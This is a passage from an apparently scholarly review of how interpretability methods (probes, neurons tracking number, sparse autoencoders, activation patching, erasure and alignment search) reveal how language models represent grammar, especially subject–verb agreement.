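Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's syntactic knowledge, and that direct tests of its behaviour remain the best measure. This is a fair judgement of probe scores, but it doesn't show that models ignore the structure that probes detect. Two models might use syntax equally well, but one might encode it in a way that is harder for a linear probe to read. And if probes often attach verbs to the wrong noun, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found, they will miss links that the model has represented correctly.

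Graichen and colleagues' review points to a similar gap between probing results and model behaviour. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the success rate was much the same for every kind of grammatical phenomenon. The models themselves, however, were better at agreement and parts of speech than at phenomena that also involve meaning, such as negation. Because probes nearly always succeed, even where the models do poorly, their results are weak evidence of how well a model knows a construction. Graichen and colleagues add that journals and conferences may favour positive results. The evidence is also narrow, since 69% of all the articles they reviewed tested only English, and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants.

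Belinkov and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was only correlational. A probe may read a noun's number from a hidden state even if the decoder takes the number from somewhere else. To test whether the decoder uses the information in the hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the translation changes. Only 19% of the articles in Graichen and colleagues' review used any kind of intervention.

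## Reading single neurons and learned dictionaries of features

Probes need labelled data, so they can only find categories that linguists have already named. Other researchers look for patterns in the activations first, then ask what the patterns mean. The earliest studies of this kind examined single neurons. More recent ones learn a large set of directions, each combining many neurons.

### Neurons that track quotations and line length

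Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict text one character at a time, using *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. Many were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks in which each neuron has a memory cell with gates that control what enters and leaves it. When the researchers coloured the text according to the value of a single cell, some cells had an obvious function. One cell's value started high on each line and fell until the line break. Others were active inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code was indented further. In one example, the quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100 characters.

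Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) built *LSTMVis*, a tool for this kind of search. The user selects a stretch of text, such as a noun phrase, and an activation threshold. The tool shows which neurons are above the threshold in that stretch, finds other passages with a similar pattern, and displays annotations such as parts of speech beside them. If the other passages are also noun phrases, the user has a hypothesis to test. Strobelt and colleagues noted that researchers studying hidden states this way had found some interpretable patterns but also significant noise.

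*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) notes that it is hard to draw quantitative conclusions from individual cells, and that inspecting them becomes less useful as networks grow. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), most neurons in recurrent networks have no clear interpretation, and other work suggests that the interpretable ones are no more important for performance than the rest. A few interpretable neurons are therefore weak evidence of how a network works unless researchers also test what those neurons contribute.

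### Two neurons for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia. They set each neuron to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. When a noun with a different grammatical number came between the subject and the verb, only zeroing neuron 776 or neuron 988 consistently reduced accuracy to about chance.

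| Text before the verb | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than ten percentage points. Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones.

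The gates explain how a neuron can hold on to the subject's number. After each word, the memory cell has the value

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is a new value computed from the current input, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. In "the boys near the car greet", the plural neuron should clear its old value at *boys* ($f_t$ near 0) and store the new one ($i_t$ near 1). Over the next three words, it should keep that value ($f_t$ near 1) and ignore *car* ($i_t$ near 0). Just before the verb, a third gate releases the stored value, which raises the probability of plural verb forms. The measured gates followed this scheme, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number.

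The gates also need to respond to where the main verb will come. Lakretz and colleagues found another neuron, 1150, whose activity depended on whether a phrase separated the subject from its verb. This neuron had strong connections to the number neurons. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that it consistently tracked the link between the main subject and its verb across various constructions.

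The network also had a cruder record of number, spread over many other neurons, which tracked only the latest noun. A classifier trained to read the subject's number from these neurons worked well for the first few words but became consistently wrong at a second noun with a different number. Tracking the latest noun is enough for easy sentences like "the boy greets", so removing any single neuron had little effect on them. Even in this unusually clear case, the network had both a local and a distributed code for grammatical number. The key findings held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

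### Changing a translation through a few neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in translation encoders without using linguistic labels. They trained 18 LSTM systems on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. They reasoned that if separately trained networks develop similar neurons, those neurons probably matter. One of their methods scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network.

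The ranking did identify important neurons. In an English-to-Spanish system, setting the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while doing the same to the bottom 50 lowered it by only two or three. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Position accounted for 92% of the variation in one such neuron's activity. Other top neurons responded to parentheses, month names or verb tense. The tense neuron in an English-to-Arabic system had close counterparts in most of the other translation systems, but not in the systems that copied English, because copying does not require identifying the tense.

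Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translation. They selected the encoder neurons that best predicted a property of the Spanish output, changed their activations for a source word, and checked whether the corresponding Spanish word now had the desired property.

| Intended change | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
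| Grammatical number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The BLEU score fell by about two points at the best success rate for tense. Many of the failed attempts removed the tense altogether, leaving 25% of past-tense words and 42% of present-tense words with no tensed counterpart. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success, but for a reader it would usually be a new error. Changing more neurons did not improve control of gender, and the researchers suspect that number and gender are more widely distributed than tense.

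The size of the change also mattered. For "the interested parties", a small change to a number neuron gave the correct singular *La parte interesada*, but a larger one gave *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense. A success rate of 21% is too low for one of the aims of the work, which was to correct gender stereotypes such as using "he" to translate a gender-neutral Turkish sentence about a doctor.

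### Why most neurons respond to unrelated things

Even the tense neuron responded to more than tense. Besides present-tense verbs, it responded weakly to plural nouns such as *videos* and *punishments*, presumably because they also end in *s*. Another neuron was strongly active for numbers, but only at the beginning of a sentence, where they usually introduce an item in a list. The image-classifier neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars is a more extreme example of a neuron with mixed responses.

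We would expect such mixtures if features do not line up with the network's coordinate axes, or if the network uses superposition to store more features than it has neurons. In LSTMs, the gates act on each neuron separately, which may explain the exceptions. Bau and colleagues also found that simple properties such as position tended to be concentrated in a few neurons, while word identity was often spread over many. They suggest this is because a word carries several kinds of linguistic information.

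### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder replaces the network's axes with a much larger set of learned directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a list $z$ with one value per feature, most of them zero. Its decoder adds up the directions of the active features, multiplied by their values, to produce an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

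The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, over many hidden states.

For example, the encoder and decoder can both use the three arrows for "city", "capitals" and "quotation", which lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with $k = 1$ and no added constants. For the hidden state (0.9, 0.1), the three scores are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54, so the encoder keeps only "city". The decoder multiplies the "city" arrow by 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0), so the squared error is 0.01.

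The other common way to enforce sparsity is an L1 penalty. Instead of fixing the number of active features, it adds the sum of their values to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Without some limit on active features, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could copy every coordinate exactly and learn nothing useful. A feature that TopK never selects receives no training signal, so developers add a second loss that makes these "dead" features help with the reconstruction.

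Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a dictionary of 34 million features, which Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. They also point out that there is no mathematical definition of when a dictionary has captured the model's own units of meaning, so people have to judge this themselves.

### Giving the features names

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads the passages in which it is most active and writes a description. A second language model can check the description by using it to predict whether the feature is active in new passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports a median accuracy of about 75% for this test, compared with 50% for guessing.

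An automatic description of a feature can get a passing score and still miss the main point. Andrylie and colleagues looked for features active almost exclusively in one language. For two of the English features, the descriptions list idioms, filler words, dates and punctuation but omit that the text is English.

Such descriptions also leave out what a feature does to the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read this directly from the model's weights, multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. One feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B promotes *freezer*, *refrigeration* and *ice*. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promote a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on the cut-offs they chose, and a feature that doesn't meet them may still have another function,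 such as directing attention.

The features that did pass had the predicted effect. Liu and Deng removed them one at a time and compared each removal with that of another feature of matched size active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on the token it was supposed to promote.

### From "the men in the park" to a plural verb

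Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to trace grammatical number through Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers and 512 numbers per hidden state. They used pairs of prompts such as "the man in the park" and "the men in the park", which differ only in the number of the subject. They measured the model's preference for singular or plural verbs by comparing the probabilities of the two forms for 367 verbs. They used many verbs because a feature that affects a single pair, such as *has* and *have*, might concern the perfect tense instead of number.

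They then searched for features whose values clearly separated the singular prompts from the plural ones, and tested which of these affected the verb. For "the men in the park", the main steps are:

1. The embedding of *men* contains several plural-noun features. One is strongest for people and organisations, as in *women*, *children* and *companies*. Another favours objects, such as *balloons* and *lamps*, and a third favours religion and the arts, as in *saints* and *poems*. The first feed-forward network adds more plural-noun features.
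2. Attention carries this information to *park*, the last token, by two routes. One is direct. The other goes through *in*, the token after the noun. There, the plural noun weakens a feature that would otherwise suppress a plural-subject feature later on.
3. At *park*, plural-verb features raise the probability of forms such as *are* and *have*. An even more important effect is the suppression of an output feature that selects singular verbs by default.

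To test a feature, the researchers ran the plural prompt with the feature set to its value from the singular prompt. They scored the result from 0, for no change in the verb preference, to 1, for the preference normally seen with the singular prompt. They also did the reverse, running the singular prompt with the feature set to its value from the plural prompt. In Pythia, the strongest plural feature in the embedding of *men* scored 0.63 in the first test but only 0.26 in the reverse.

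The same analysis explained a common error. In "the lawyers that the minister…", the next verb should agree with *minister*, but Pythia often favours a plural verb. The plural-subject feature spread from *lawyers* to every token of the inner clause, and removing it from the last token greatly reduced the problem. Removing it everywhere would presumably harm agreement with *lawyers* later in the sentence.

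The account traces how number information travels through the model but leaves out how the model identifies the subject. In a transformer, this depends on the query and key vectors, whose dot products determine how much one token attends to another. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on these vectors too, and studied an attention head that carried 56% of the plural signal from the subject to the last token. Removing a single learned feature cut the signal by more than half for 11.0% of the features, compared with 11.6% of random directions. The learned features were therefore no better than random directions for explaining how the head finds the subject.

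One feature was misleading. Setting it by hand at the end of prompts like "the man that the dog sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal runs, however, its value followed the grammatical number of *dog*, not *man*, so the model could not have been using it to make the next verb agree with *man*. A feature can therefore change the output as predicted even when the model does not normally use it to produce that output.

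### Whether only the plural is marked

In three of the four sets of prompts, the search found no singular-noun features that affected the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default. Linguists call such a contrast privative, as opposed to binary, where both values are marked. Many linguists also regard the singular as the unmarked number in human languages, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the asymmetry comes from the text that models and people learn from.

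To see whether this holds in larger models, they trained autoencoders on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Their quick search method missed important features in these models, so they tested all 16,384 features for Gemma and all 32,768 for Llama. The table gives the scores for the strongest plural feature in each model. "Removing" the feature means setting it to its singular value in a plural prompt, and "adding" it means setting it to its plural value in a singular prompt. In the second kind of prompt, the verb has to agree with the inner noun.

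| Model | "the men in the park": removing | adding | "the man that the dogs": removing | adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Nearly all the important features in the larger models were again plural, except for one singular feature in Llama. Removing the plural feature had a larger effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it had the larger effect in Llama. This difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three models represent number in the same way.

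The lack of singular features could also come from the autoencoder. Suppose a model marks both values, representing singular nouns as (1, −1) and plural nouns as (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, −1) and (0, 2) reproduces both exactly. The first direction is equally active for all nouns, so it looks like a "noun" feature, and only the second distinguishes singular from plural. A search for features that differ between the two would find a plural feature but no singular one, even though the model represents them symmetrically.

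Other networks need not work the same way. The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues had one neuron for singular subjects and another for plural ones. Its default was probably the plural verb, which is more frequent in English because it has the same form as the infinitive. Even Pythia has a strong singular feature at its output, so the privative reading applies to its nouns but not its verbs. There is good evidence in all three models that plural features affect the verb, but much weaker evidence that number is privative.

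### Different dictionaries for the same hidden states

Pythia's separate plural features for people, objects and the arts are an example of feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that some of the splits they found are spurious. For instance, two plural-noun features had almost identical effects on everything that followed. For prompts like "the men in the park", the scores of the eight plural features in Pythia's embeddings add up to about 3.5, although a score of 1 represents a complete change from plural to singular. The features must therefore overlap or interact, so we cannot infer from their number how many kinds of plural the model distinguishes.

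*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes two related problems. In absorption, a specific feature suppresses a general one. For example, a feature for *men* might include the plural direction, so the general plural feature stays inactive for that word. The sparsity rule encourages this because it favors one active feature over two. Someone who relied on the plural feature would then find that it misses some plural words for no apparent reason. In composition, one feature combines several concepts that should be separate.

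These problems make it unlikely that two dictionaries will agree completely. A dictionary with one general plural feature may reproduce the hidden states as well as a dictionary with three specialised ones, and which of them training produces could depend on the dictionary's size or its random starting weights. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the features of standard autoencoders as often unstable and noisy, citing work by Paulo and Belrose. Solinsky and Pakhomov found fewer relevant number features in the larger models, even with larger dictionaries, and each model had one plural feature that was the strongest in every construction. This is encouraging, but they compared dictionaries for different models, which does not show whether two dictionaries for the same model would agree.

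An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states accurately by picking up regularities in the training text, such as how often each token occurs, even if the model has learned no grammar. The autoencoders for Pythia explained 80% to 90% of the variation in most of its hidden states, but autoencoders for an untrained copy of Pythia did about equally well. The effects on verb choice are much better evidence that the model has learned grammar.

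### Dictionaries designed for language

Several newer designs try to build in some of the structure of language. Matryoshka autoencoders require a small group of features to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, and the remaining features add detail. This encourages the first group to represent general concepts. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE goes further by arranging features in a tree, where a specific "child" feature can be active only if its more general "parent" is.

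Researchers had identified pairs of parent and child features by checking whether the parent is almost always active when the child is. Cao and colleagues show that this is not enough. They found a parent feature for time words such as *today* and *morning* whose supposed children included one for *Republican* and *Democrat*, because the parent was slightly active on the political words. They therefore also required the directions of both features to point towards the child's concept, which they locate by training a linear probe. By this standard, Tree SAEs learned many more coherent pairs than earlier designs, while matching or exceeding them on splitting, absorption and reconstruction. However, they trained the Tree SAE to satisfy the same conditions they used to judge it, which partly explains its advantage in coherent pairs.

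Bhalla and colleagues argue that standard autoencoders tend to learn shallow patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, because they treat each token independently. The topic of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammatical properties change quickly. Their temporal autoencoder therefore reserves 20% of its features for stable information. An additional loss trains these features to have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values in unrelated texts. The remaining features capture what these miss.

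The design separated the two kinds of information fairly well. The stable features grouped exam questions by subject, while the others grouped tokens by part of speech. The temporal autoencoder was much better than earlier ones at recovering the topic and source of a text, with little or no loss on parts of speech. It reconstructed the hidden states of Pythia-160m almost as accurately, explaining 94% of the variation instead of 95%. But the balance depends on training choices. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy on the source of the text by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. For someone interested in grammar, the supposed bias of standard autoencoders may even be an advantage.

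Some features are specific to one language. Andrylie and colleagues searched for them among about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, using texts in 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active in at least 98% of the texts in that language and less than half as often, per token, in any other. They found 540, mostly in the middle and later layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had relatively little effect on others, and strengthening them could switch the output to that language.

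Grammatical features can also span several languages. The output feature that promotes plural verbs in Pythia also promotes French *sont* and Portuguese *são* ("they are"), and Italian *hanno* ("they have").

### Dictionaries compared with probes

A probe is usually better than an autoencoder for a category that researchers have already defined, because it learns the category directly from labelled examples. An autoencoder may split, absorb or miss the category. Labels also made autoencoders more reliable in Zhang and McCoy's tests. Bhalla and colleagues doubt that autoencoders have any advantage over probes for detecting well-known, easily measured harms.

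The features are competitive on some tasks. Andrylie and colleagues identified the language of a text by counting which language-specific features were active, and did about as well as fastText, a standard text classifier. But they had selected those features using texts labelled by language, so the result was not purely unsupervised.

Autoencoders are more useful than probes when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe can find only what someone already suspects. Bhalla and colleagues applied theirs to pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. The rejected answers had more of the features for violence and crime, as expected, but also more of those for formal language and quotations. This led the researchers to notice that the rejected answers were often longer, and that a model trained on the data might learn to prefer short, unhelpful replies.

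## Changing hidden states to test a linguistic interpretation

Suppose a language model continues "the keys next to the counter" with *are*, and a probe finds that the hidden state of *keys* marks it as plural. To test whether the model uses this mark, researchers can change it to singular and run the later layers as usual. If the model relies on the mark, it should now predict *is*. If it still predicts *are*, the later layers either don't use the mark or get the number from somewhere else.

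For example, a network whose hidden states have only two coordinates might choose *are* whenever 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second is above zero.

| Noun | Hidden state | Number score | State after erasing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *key* | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| *keys* | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| *boys* | (−1.2, 3.4) | 2 | (−2.4, 1.8) |

The number score is the dot product of the state with (0.6, 0.8), so this direction encodes grammatical number.

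### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased linguistic properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then subtracted from every state the part that lies along the probe's direction $w$, here scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

In the example, this gives *key* and *keys* the same state, so no later layer can distinguish them. In a real network, a probe may still be able to predict the property from other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the remaining directions, removed the one it used, and repeated this until a probe did at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most frequent label.

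Removing directions can damage a model even if those directions are unrelated to the property. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. In a separate test, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss came mainly from the erased property and not from something correlated with it, such as a word's position in the sentence.

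| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
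| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right because it could see them in this test. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about the 12 coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. This is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words.

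Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can detect but the model does not use, at least from this layer on. The probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most frequent label, yet erasing this information did not hurt the model's performance. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasing a property hurt performance.

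The result for syntactic relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states leaves only 30. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When the words were masked, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal.

Erasure has a further drawback for studying agreement, because it leaves the noun neither singular nor plural. If the model then defaults to the singular verb, it will get the verb wrong after "the keys next to the counter" but right after "the key next to the counter". Replacing singular with plural, or plural with singular, is a better way to test a specific claim about number.

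### Copying a state from another sentence

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from the same model's run on another sentence. The sentence that supplies the state is called the source, and the sentence that receives it is called the base.

1. Run the source, "the keys next to the counter", and save the hidden state of *keys* at a chosen layer.
2. Run the base, "the key next to the counter", but put the saved state in place of the state of *key*.
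3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the probabilities of *is* and *are*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the same procedure for facts in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* If copying a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" makes the model output "Paris", that state matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Copying a whole state transfers everything in it. If the source is "the boys next to the counter", the base receives plural number, but it also receives the noun *boys* in place of *key*. In the lowest layer, copying the state is the same as changing the word in the text, so a change in the verb is unsurprising. Copying single neurons is more selective, but it works only if separate neurons encode the property. In the example, copying the second neuron of *boys* into *key* gives (−2, 3.4). This state has a number score of 1.52, so the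 verb changes, but other information in the state changes too.

Researchers can instead copy only the part of the state along one direction $v$ of length one:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

With $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the number scores of *boys* and *key* differ by 4, so the base state becomes (−2, −1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 2.2). This is the state of *keys*, so the change made the noun plural without turning it into a different noun.

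### Learning which part to swap

Nobody knows the right direction in a real network beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it from the effects of interventions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the operation as rotating the base and source states, swapping part of the rotated states, and rotating the result back before the run continues. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the aim as localising a variable to a low-dimensional subspace.

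A suitable rotation turns the state of *key* into (−2, 1), that of *keys* into (2, 1) and that of *boys* into (2, 3). The first coordinate then encodes grammatical number, and the second identifies the noun. Replacing the first coordinate of *key* with that of *boys* gives (2, 1), and rotating back gives the original state of *keys*, as before.

Training starts with a random rotation, performs swaps on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's output after each swap is the intended one. The network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict a label, the rotation is trained to produce the intended change in the network's output, so its success depends on what the later layers do with the state.

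The rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses hidden states so that parts of them can match an algorithm's variables. (It has nothing to do with word alignment in translation.)

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The intended output comes from a hypothesis about how the network works, written as a small algorithm. For agreement, it might have two steps:

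1. Set the variable $N$ to the number of the subject.
2. Output *are* if $N$ is plural, and *is* otherwise.

Researchers can intervene on this algorithm too, by running it on the base sentence with the value of $N$ from the source. If swapping some part of the network's hidden state always has the same effect as swapping $N$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's, measures how close a network comes to this.

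The four sentences that begin "the key" or "the keys" and end "next to the counter" or "next to the counters" form 16 pairs of base and source, counting each sentence paired with itself. If a swap gives the correct output in 14 of them, the accuracy is 87.5%. A swap with no effect still scores 50%, because in eight pairs both subjects are singular or both are plural, so the verb should stay the same.

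Copying the entire hidden state from the source at the end of the phrase would score 100%, because the model would then produce the source's output. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the swapped part is small, or if the answer also depends on something that should stay unchanged from the base.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that scores of 100% are uncommon in practice. They report about 85% for an earlier study of how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, even on inputs quite unlike the training examples. They think a higher score justifies more confidence in using the algorithm as a stand-in for the network. How much confidence it justifies depends on which alignment maps the researchers allow.

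### When the alignment map can be any function

A second algorithm for agreement first checks whether the subject and the last noun have the same number. If they do, it gives the verb the last noun's number. Otherwise, it gives the verb the opposite number. This is a strange way to choose a verb, but it always produces the correct form.

The two algorithms produce different outputs only under intervention. Suppose the base is "the keys next to the counter" and the source is "the keys next to the counters". Under the ordinary algorithm, the value copied from the source into the base is "plural", so the output is *are*. Under the strange one, the copied value is "same number", which the algorithm applies to the singular *counter* to output *is*.

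Suppose a network's state at the end of the phrase has two coordinates, $s$ for the subject and $l$ for the last noun, each 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The verb it outputs depends only on $s$. An alignment map can re-express the state as $(s \times l,\ l)$, whose first coordinate is 1 when the two nouns have the same number. The inverse map recovers $s$ by dividing the first coordinate by the second. For the pair above, the base state (1, −1) becomes (−1, −1), the swap changes it to (1, −1), and the inverse map returns (−1, −1). The network then outputs *is*, as the strange algorithm predicts.

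| Swapped part | Accuracy for the ordinary algorithm | Accuracy for the strange algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| $l$, which has no effect on the verb | 50% | 50% |
| $s$ | 100% | 50% |
| $s \times l$ | 50% | 100% |

The network has not changed, yet it matches either algorithm perfectly. The multiplication took place in the alignment map, which is no longer linear.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues extends this to any network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

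1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as the set of all texts does.
2. Different inputs always have different hidden states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

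In effect, the alignment map in the proof contains a lookup table. Because every input has its own hidden state, the map can convert each state into the value of the algorithm's variable and keep the rest of the information in spare coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can convert the result into a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

The assumptions are mild for language models. The second assumption is close to the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. The third can fail in theory, because some network designs make certain words impossible to output, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Méloux and colleagues had already counted many perfect matches in tiny networks, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers networks of any size.

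Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which changes to the coordinates are harmless. If a block of coordinates together encodes one concept, researchers can apply any invertible transformation within the block, and swapping the whole block will keep its meaning. Mixing coordinates from different blocks can destroy that meaning. Their example amounts to the change from $s$ to $s \times l$. In the new coordinates, no fixed value makes the subject singular, because the right value depends on the last noun. This result explains why two studies can disagree about individual coordinates and still agree about a subspace. But it assumes that the blocks already match the right concepts, so it cannot show which of the two agreement algorithms a network uses.

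### Perfect matches in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. In the task, the model reads a short text that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse, then picks the name that has to come last.

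Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of all four sizes before training, when their weights were random. After training, the match was worse for the two smaller models. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every step from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption is that the network solves the task.

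Linear maps, by contrast, approached a perfect match for the largest model only once it had finished training, and their accuracy rose roughly as its performance on the task improved. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues said they could not formally justify the intuition that these results favour linear representations.

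Another of their experiments provides better support for linear maps because the right answer was known. They trained a small network to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" in that form, with a variable for each bracket. The formula "B and (A or C)" always gives the same result but has different intermediate steps. From the second layer, where the network had learned to hold these variables, linear maps matched the network to the first formula perfectly and to the second with about 75% accuracy. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, linear maps again matched the right formula better, with about 65% accuracy for the other. Non-linear maps matched both networks to both formulas almost perfectly.

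Sun and Toneva also found that linear comparisons can distinguish algorithms. On a similar task with names, they scored how similar models' computations were. Earlier studies had found that the Pythia models share one circuit for this task and the GPT-2 models share another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

However, a method restricted to linear maps would miss codes like the one in Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks, which stored sequences by magnitude. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers faced much the same choice with probes.

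### New sentences and new names

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this, and describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting because building it requires perfect information about the hidden states and the network.

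Their main experiments partly answer the objection, because the researchers trained the maps on examples and tested them on new sentences. However, the same names appeared in both sets. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained network. Non-linear maps still matched the algorithm to the trained network perfectly, and linear maps did reasonably well.

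The untrained network's perfect scores therefore probably depended on memorising how it represented particular names. Testing a map on new words is a good way to catch this. In a study of agreement, for example, a map trained on *key* and *boy* should also work for *lamp* and *teacher*. But a trained network may represent the number of both nouns in a regular way, in which case the map that multiplies $s$ by $l$ would also work for new nouns and so pass this test.

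### Directions that work only under intervention

Even a rotation can produce an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input $x$ unchanged. It has three neurons with the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third neuron. The first is disconnected, because its value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

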